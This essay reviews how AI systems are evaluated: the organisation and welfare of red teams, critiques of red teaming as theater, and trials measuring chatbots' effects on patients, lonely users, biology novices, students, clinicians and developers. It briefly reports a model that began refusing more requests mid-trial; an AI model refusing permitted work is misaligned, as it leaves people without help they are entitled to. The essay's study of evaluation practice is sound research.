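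In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) had warned about the same problem in companies. The essay, by four members of Microsoft's research division, is an argument rather than an empirical study. It draws on the history of content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media. Many platforms first gave this work to their own engineers and other employees, who followed their instincts under the rule "Feel bad? Take it down" and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake if they decide in private what their testers should look for.

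The later interviews support the general point that testers' backgrounds influence what they test. Only three interviewees came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether large AI companies have repeated the platforms' mistake.

### What the work does to testers

Gillespie and colleagues also compare working conditions. Social media companies came to rely on contractors, who had less job security and often worked overseas, and red teaming has begun to rely on contractors too. Employees have more job security, but they may be unable to refuse a task or speak publicly about it. Some outside experts receive software credits or prestige instead of money.

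Testers' status also affects what happens to their findings, because an intern who finds a serious fault is in a poor position to insist that a senior engineer fix it. Ren and colleagues heard about one project in which six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The work can also be distressing. Content moderators review material that other people have posted, whereas red teamers have to create it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". The tester plays a racist or a sex trafficker, coaxes harmful material out of the model, documents it and starts again. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which testers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. These testers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the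 job.

Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't fully prevent stress. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. The participants knew she was not real but showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker, but still present, when participants could communicate with her only through text.

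Nobody knows how many testers suffer lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their task. Much of the argument for concern comes from studies of moderators, soldiers and actors, whose work only partly resembles red teaming.

There is better evidence that some employers offer little help. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about had no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or kept quiet. One interviewee said her company had gradually given the testing of pornographic output to women after some of the men doing it complained or left, and that managers considered women more "stable".

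Gillespie and colleagues list some basic protections: warnings about disturbing content, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to opt out. Pendse and colleagues add ideas from other professions. Actors, for example, use short routines after a performance to separate themselves from their character. Testers could do something similar by keeping a separate account for their attacks and talking with colleagues afterward about how a session felt. Managers could vary the assignments and tell testers which safety features resulted from their work.

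Some of these measures are hard to apply. Confidentiality agreements can stop testers from talking about what they have seen, and contractors may have no health insurance. Testers may not welcome having their moods monitored, since it means their employer is watching them more closely. At DEF CON in 2023, nobody used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues warn against concluding that nobody needed them, because people may avoid therapy out of shame or not realise it could help.

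Research on content moderators gives some reason to favour support from colleagues. According to Pendse and colleagues, Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed. The most distressed moderators may be the most likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the services fail.

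Distress might also make a red team less effective. Other research has linked persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity, and testers need creativity to invent attacks. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest that healthier teams could find more weaknesses, but present this as a question for future studies.

### The charge of "security theater"

Critics use the phrase "security theater" for precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply it cautiously to red teaming. They consider the practice useful but object to companies and regulators treating it as an answer to every possible risk.

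One study examined six red-teaming exercises that organisers or journalists had described publicly, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three cases. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems.

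No developer withheld a model, but this is weak evidence that the red teaming was theater. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, which would probably miss a product that a company had quietly abandoned. Developers can also repair a model instead of withholding it. In every case, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so the exercises were not just for show. The lack of information about repairs is a stronger criticism, because outsiders cannot tell whether developers fixed a fault or ignored it.

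The interviews in China partly support the charge that red teaming is theater. The retailer that wanted to be second least compliant was treating safety mainly as a way to avoid a regulator's attention. But the attack on the weather software was not theater, because it exposed a real weakness and went wrong only when managers reacted to it. In Microsoft's account of its own red team, by contrast, developers repaired a faulty video component that testers had found. Companies choose which successes to publish, and testers with a grievance may be more willing to give interviews, so neither kind of source shows which outcome is more common.

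In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a different criticism, based on 26 interviews about red teaming practice and observations of three public events. They did the research for the Data & Society research institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Testers mostly sent prompts to systems that companies had already built, so members of the public could find faults and learn how AI fails but had no direct say in the design. Many of Ren and colleagues' interviewees also said that red teaming started late.

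Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a system as well as the system itself. They cite research that traced the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly to practices that people had come to regard as normal. At a company making a meal planner, for example, a red team might ask who has the authority to stop a launch and whether anyone has ever used it.

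Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to start before a product exists and continue until it is retired. At each stage, red teams would ask how the model, its users and other software might fail together. They also want companies to combine red teaming with other kinds of testing. Feffer and colleagues agree, since a team that is good at eliciting hate speech may never check whether the model helps with phishing. A 2023 Data & Society policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues had already made a similar point in its title, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*.

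To keep findings from being lost, Majumdar and colleagues propose that companies record each one, rank it by risk, repair it and test the repair. Companies need not fix every flaw, but they should know which ones remain. Majumdar and colleagues also want a shared system for reporting flaws, because a weakness in one model may affect others. They want legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had reason to want such protection, because OpenAI had cut off the interviewee's laboratory from its models for red teaming that broke its terms of use.

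Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they want reports to state what resources the team used, whether it met the goals set beforehand, what fixes followed and what other tests the system underwent. They also want reports to name any important risks that the team knowingly left out. They describe the list as a starting point and leave later research to test how well it works.

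### What a clean report can hide

These problems matter when a red team reports finding nothing serious. Suppose red teams test 100 meal planners, 50 of which have a serious fault. With a broad brief and enough time, they find and report 45 of the faults. The other 55 planners receive a clean report, but five of them, or 9%, are faulty.

Now suppose that the brief covers the faults in only 30 of the 50 faulty planners. The testers are tired and find 25 of those 30, and managers leave 10 of the 25 out of the final reports. Then 85 planners receive a clean report, and 35 of them, or 41%, are faulty. The clean reports could have the same wording in both cases.

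A reader could spot the narrow brief if the report listed what the team had not tested, and could partly judge from staffing and working hours whether the testers had enough time and rest. The ten missing findings are harder to detect, because a manager who can stop a test can usually also decide what goes into the report. To find them, someone who does not answer to that manager would need to see the testers' original records. Ren and colleagues suggest that red teams form alliances with outside groups, which are often freer to speak.

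## Trials with recruited users in controlled settings

In the most controlled kind of field test, evaluators give recruited people a set task and a live system, then compare their results with those of people who did the same task another way. Such a trial can show whether people who simply want help do better with the system than without it, which a red team's findings don't show.

### What a field test needs

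In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues ask for randomisation, blinding and repeated sessions. If parents could choose whether to use the meal planner, the most careful ones might choose it, and their care would make the planner look safer than it is. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so each group should have a similar number of careful parents. Blinding means hiding who is in which group, so that expectations don't influence the results. This is difficult with AI, because a parent can tell a chatbot from a cookbook. Researchers can still hide which of several chatbots a participant is using, or keep the people who score the results from knowing who used a chatbot.

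Evaluators should use logs and surveys to study people's behaviour alongside the system's outputs. The log might show that the planner suggested a cashew pesto, and the survey might show that the parent noticed the nuts and cooked something else. Evaluators need both records for each parent, because group totals would not show whether the parents who received unsafe menus were the ones who checked them.

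The scenarios should be realistic without putting anyone in danger, and the trial needs a protocol for research on human subjects, which an ethics committee usually reviews. Schwartz and colleagues want annotators to mark answers right or wrong and also describe what happened in each dialogue. In the almond biscuit case, an annotator might record that the parent had not mentioned the allergy again.

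### How people lost good medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run between August and October 2024, that tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

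The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. This gave 600 responses per group.

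Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, nearly half of the control group did.

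The conversations show where the advice was lost:

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. One reason is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

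An even larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, since participants' final answers included one only about half as often as the conversations did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had trouble telling the good suggestions from the bad, and 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, only slightly more than among the chatbots' suggestions.

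The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. When two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain, GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme example of inconsistency, since the messages were very similar. But only one of the two people had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

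The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 on average. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, whose members filled in the same form.

Testing the models alone did little to predict these problems. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Exam questions come with the symptoms already selected, but participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. They also had to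 decide which of the model's suggestions to believe, which the benchmark doesn't test either.

### Effects that build up over weeks

Bean's participants answered one or two scenarios each, too few to show how habits form. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial on loneliness and dependence by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

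The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine conditions in total. Weekly surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The researchers compared the survey answers with the participants' conversations, which contained more than 300,000 messages.

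Over the four weeks, the 981 people who completed the trial became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) had already shown the need for such a group, because loneliness also fell in the control group of its week-long experiment. A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared users of the companion chatbot Replika with people who used no AI.

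Fang and colleagues could still compare their own groups. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, they found that voice users ended the trial less lonely and less dependent on it than text users. These advantages shrank with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot makes this result harder to interpret. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for people using text. If a voice affects people partly by making them talk for longer, the adjustment removes part of its effect.

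People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended on it more. The differences were small. On a loneliness scale from one to four, people whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.03 points higher on average. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so they can't tell whether heavy use caused the loneliness. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might have used the chatbot more as a result.

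For the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, users of the text version ended up lonelier and more dependent than users of either voice version. An evaluator who read only the chatbot's replies might have judged the text version the most supportive. Automated classifiers found empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% of the expressive voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's, and it was also the most likely to remind people of the value of human relationships. Fang and colleagues suggest that the emotional intensity of the text conversations may have encouraged reliance, though they did not test this explanation separately.

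### When the task is physical

Other trials measure whether AI helps people do something they could not do before. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use the internet and leading chatbots, while the rest could use the internet without AI. Their tasks represented skills that biosecurity experts fear AI could make easier to acquire.

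Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so AI may have helped a little. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

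Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected more people to finish and AI to help more. On average, they predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

AI made a much clearer difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies had different tasks and participants, but the contrast fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Novices may also have had trouble asking the right questions or recognising a wrong answer.

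Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Those scores measured the models' knowledge of biology, but not how much of it a beginner could use at a laboratory bench. The participants' expectations were also an unreliable guide to how useful AI would be. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to find it less helpful.

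*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests, with their yes-or-no answers, don't make sense for this kind of study. It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Hong's trial partly supports this view, since its record of intermediate steps was more informative than its completion rate. But without the internet-only group, nobody could have known how far the novices would have got with a search engine, and a trial can include such a control group while still describing closely what people do.

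### Paid participants, invented stakes and replaced models

Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 and used invented cases to protect them, so choosing the wrong action did not harm anyone's health. They acknowledge that these cases lacked the urgency and stress of real symptoms. A frightened patient might question a chatbot more carefully or give a more confused account. Participants also had a written description of their symptoms, whereas a real patient has to notice them first.

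In the loneliness trial, participants received $100 for completing all four weeks. They talked with the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, so many were probably just doing what the researchers had asked. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final group, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who would soon have given up on the chatbot.

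Others who run such trials have had similar problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, most of them at RAND or universities, interviewed 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Most interviewees worked in the United States. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about the companies' unpublished trials.

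Recruiting the right people was often difficult. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real criminals. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI helps less-skilled attackers by having 157 participants attempt cybersecurity challenges. Such participants can have the same level of skill as those attackers, but they don't have the same motives.

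Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee thought complete beginners would benefit little, but the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A result could therefore go out of date even if the model stayed the same. Interviewees suggested measuring people's experience beforehand and dividing experienced users evenly between the groups, or giving everyone some training. Hong's participants had four hours of training, which may not have been enough.

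Control groups without AI are also becoming harder to find, because search engines and office software now include it. Hong's team had to block AI summaries in search results, and four people in the internet group still later admitted using AI tools occasionally. Excluding these four people did not change the conclusions. The practitioners recommend restricted laptops and keeping the groups apart. They also suggest an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Rewards for success make people try harder, as they might in real life, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

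A model can change during a trial too. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name was the same. If every participant gets the new version at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result no longer applies to one fixed system. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group newly released models in August 2025, when the trial was well under way, so they measured the effect of having the best chatbots available that summer.

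Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers keep a labelled version of a model available until a trial ends. This would make the results easier to interpret, but the model would still be old by the time they were published. Bean's team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models were available.

Bean's result may not apply to today's chatbots because the trial tested older models. A newer model might ask whether the headache came on suddenly and explain its advice more clearly, but its mistakes might also be more convincing. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, we can't assume either that the problem remains or that better models have solved it.

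Shared tasks would make trials cheaper to repeat, and the practitioners want organisations to build collections of them together. They also want clearer reports, because the documents developers publish with their models sometimes don't specify whether participants had a day or a week. If details are sensitive, researchers could publish a summary and show the rest to approved readers. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose common standards for such trials, drawing on medicine, economics and psychology.

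Control and realism still conflict. A longer trial in ordinary surroundings lets people behave more naturally, but it gives them more chances to share a chatbot with the control group. Paskov and colleagues therefore advise governments to rely on several studies with different designs.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Language models can play the user at little cost and don't drop out of studies, so evaluators could run thousands of simulated conversations whenever a developer releases a new model. Practitioners in the RAND study thought AI agents could help in pilots by exposing badly designed tasks before participants arrive. Paskov and colleagues recommend using AI agents to supplement human participants, not replace them.

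Bean and colleagues tested such a substitute by telling GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, giving it a scenario and letting it consult each of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%.

The simulated patients were also poor guides to which scenarios people would find difficult. Their success at naming conditions had no clear relationship to that of the human participants, and their choices of action were only weakly related. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action in either all ten runs or none. People's answers varied much more. An evaluator who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how helpful the chatbots were and might have tried to fix the wrong scenarios.

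That experiment used a single simulator from 2024. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase, with the same AI agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

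The simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to provide all the details at once, while real people might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. They also complained less when something went wrong. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The people were paid volunteers playing a part, so actual customers may differ from the simulators even more.

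Making simulators more realistic is difficult. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following their instructions. In a small experiment, the researchers told another simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

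Among OpenAI's GPT models, the more capable ones generally imitated people better, but this did not hold reliably in other model families. The best simulator scored 76.0 for similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, which researchers could check by repeating the comparison.

Other research is also mixed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which role-playing models were too predictable and cooperative to represent people well. But Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues, which found that simulators matched human evaluations better when they had a profile of the user. The earlier studies mostly concerned ordinary chat, so their results may not apply to agents that carry out tasks.

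Replacing people as judges causes problems too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, and was more willing to use it again. The benchmark's automatic scoring also often disagreed with the participants. In surveys after each conversation, they judged 70.6% of its recorded failures to be successes. In some of these, the agent may have correctly refused a request that the company's rules did not allow.

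Zhou and colleagues suggest first using simulated users to compare many agents, then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluators know not to trust the simulated ranking. This could save a lot of work in customer service, where much of what matters happens in the conversation. It would help less with the meal planner. A simulated parent can ask for a week of menus, but it doesn't shop or cook, so the evaluators would have to guess whether a real parent would read the label on the pesto.

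## Trials in clinics, schools and workplaces

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was very accurate in the laboratory. When nurses in Thailand began using it with patients, its usefulness also depended on the lighting, the internet connection and the distance to the nearest eye specialist. Mistakes and delays have consequences in a working clinic, and staff have to fit a new tool into routines they share with colleagues and managers. A tool can also affect people who never use it, as this one affected the patients.

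For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The software was an image classifier from before the era of chatbots. Before they had the software, nurses photographed patients' retinas and emailed the pictures in batches to a specialist, who usually replied in one or two weeks. The software could give an answer while the patient was still there. Some nurses also hoped it would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

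To avoid mistakes, the software rejected photographs that were too dark or blurred. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. These patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Uploading images was also slow. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

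Accuracy figures don't capture these problems. If the software rejects 21 photographs out of 100, 21 people have to travel, however accurate it is on the other 79. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study of the Thai screening programme, put the system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease at 94.7%, which is consistent with everything the nurses complained about.

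The researchers reduced the problem by changing the procedure. Beede, the study's lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records, so that only people who needed an appointment had to travel.

### Getting clinicians to act on advice

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, often ignored good advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert pops up and the clinician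 has to acknowledge it, but can still go ahead.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Splitting the staff within each clinic mattered because the clinics serve different kinds of patients. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

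A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March on, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made one fewer diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in about every 14.

The doctors who rated the care often disagreed about what counted as an error, scoring only 0.22 to 0.29 out of a possible 1 for agreement. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement should not have favoured either group. Their reliance on the notes alone is a more serious concern, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better than it was. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

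Penda had to revise the tool a lot before clinicians followed its advice. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically, but had difficulty choosing when it should run. In one design, the software checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished a section of the notes.

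Testers found other faults before the launch. Dismissing a red alert could trigger another check, which sometimes led to a string of irrelevant pop-ups. An early design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

Penda's staff found some problems only by watching clinicians at work. With so many people using the system at once, replies arrived too slowly to be useful, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

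Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without AI Consult, it ran the software silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits ended this way in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda then had strong performers in each clinic coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

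The effect on errors grew as well. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Later, they made 13% fewer. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda was also speeding up the software and adjusting its alerts that month, and clinicians were still getting used to it. But testing GPT-4o alone would not have revealed the change.

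During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Some may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts, which would not necessarily help the patient.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

The 2025 study could not show whether patients in the AI group recovered better. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

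A second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main measure. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again ran GPT-4o. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

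Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though either difference could be due to chance. The adjustment reverses the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more, so the tool may have a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

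Reviewers preferred the AI group's notes, which had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Better decisions may have made little difference to recovery because few treatments failed anyway and a patient's health depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

Clinicians also continued to disregard advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, this trial added no incentives for using the tool, so clinicians were largely left to decide for themselves.

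The patients never saw AI Consult, and both groups were equally satisfied with their visits. The AI group spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, and running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning such a system would be higher.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

Penda's clinicians kept the tool throughout the trial, but researchers at a high school in Turkey took AI away after each practice session to see what students had learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students there in about 50 mathematics classes in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

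Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a simple chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had given it the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

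The table adds each tutor's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Both tutors would have seemed helpful if judged by practice scores alone.

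Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were mainly using the tutor as a "crutch", asking for solutions without working through the problems. GPT-4's mistakes were another possible cause of the damage, since GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. If the mistakes had been the cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The mistakes greatly reduced practice scores but had little further effect on the exam. A more accurate model might not stop students from copying, and could even make copying more rewarding.

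The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment did not measure what students remembered later. Contractor and Reyes tested this in a more recent experiment with undergraduates and found that AI improved learning and that the gains were still present a week later. Students who used the AI to explain concepts went on to write better essays without it, while those who had it generate text lost their improvement once they could no longer use it. Both experiments suggest that students benefit more from AI that leaves some of the work to them.

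### Feeling faster

Students in the Turkish experiment misjudged their own progress. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

Experienced software developers can also misjudge how AI affects their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. They fixed the list beforehand because AI can inflate measures such as the number of lines written without getting more work done.

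The trial ran from February to June 2025, and developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted time savings of 38–39%.

Screen recordings helped explain the delay. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions unavailable to the AI. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

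Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Lower effort would be a benefit, but a trial that measures only time would not detect it.

All 36 clinicians who had AI Consult and answered a survey said it improved their care, though another 21 did not reply. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. That visit took place after the trial. Even during the trial, such a case might not have shown up in the results, because a missed heart defect need not cause obvious trouble within 14 days.

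### Work that moves to someone else

AI can also save one person time by giving someone else more work. In Thailand, patients had to make extra journeys because the software was cautious. In Turkey, teachers had to write out solutions and common mistakes for GPT Tutor. METR's trial measured the time developers spent correcting code after a colleague had reviewed it, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing it.

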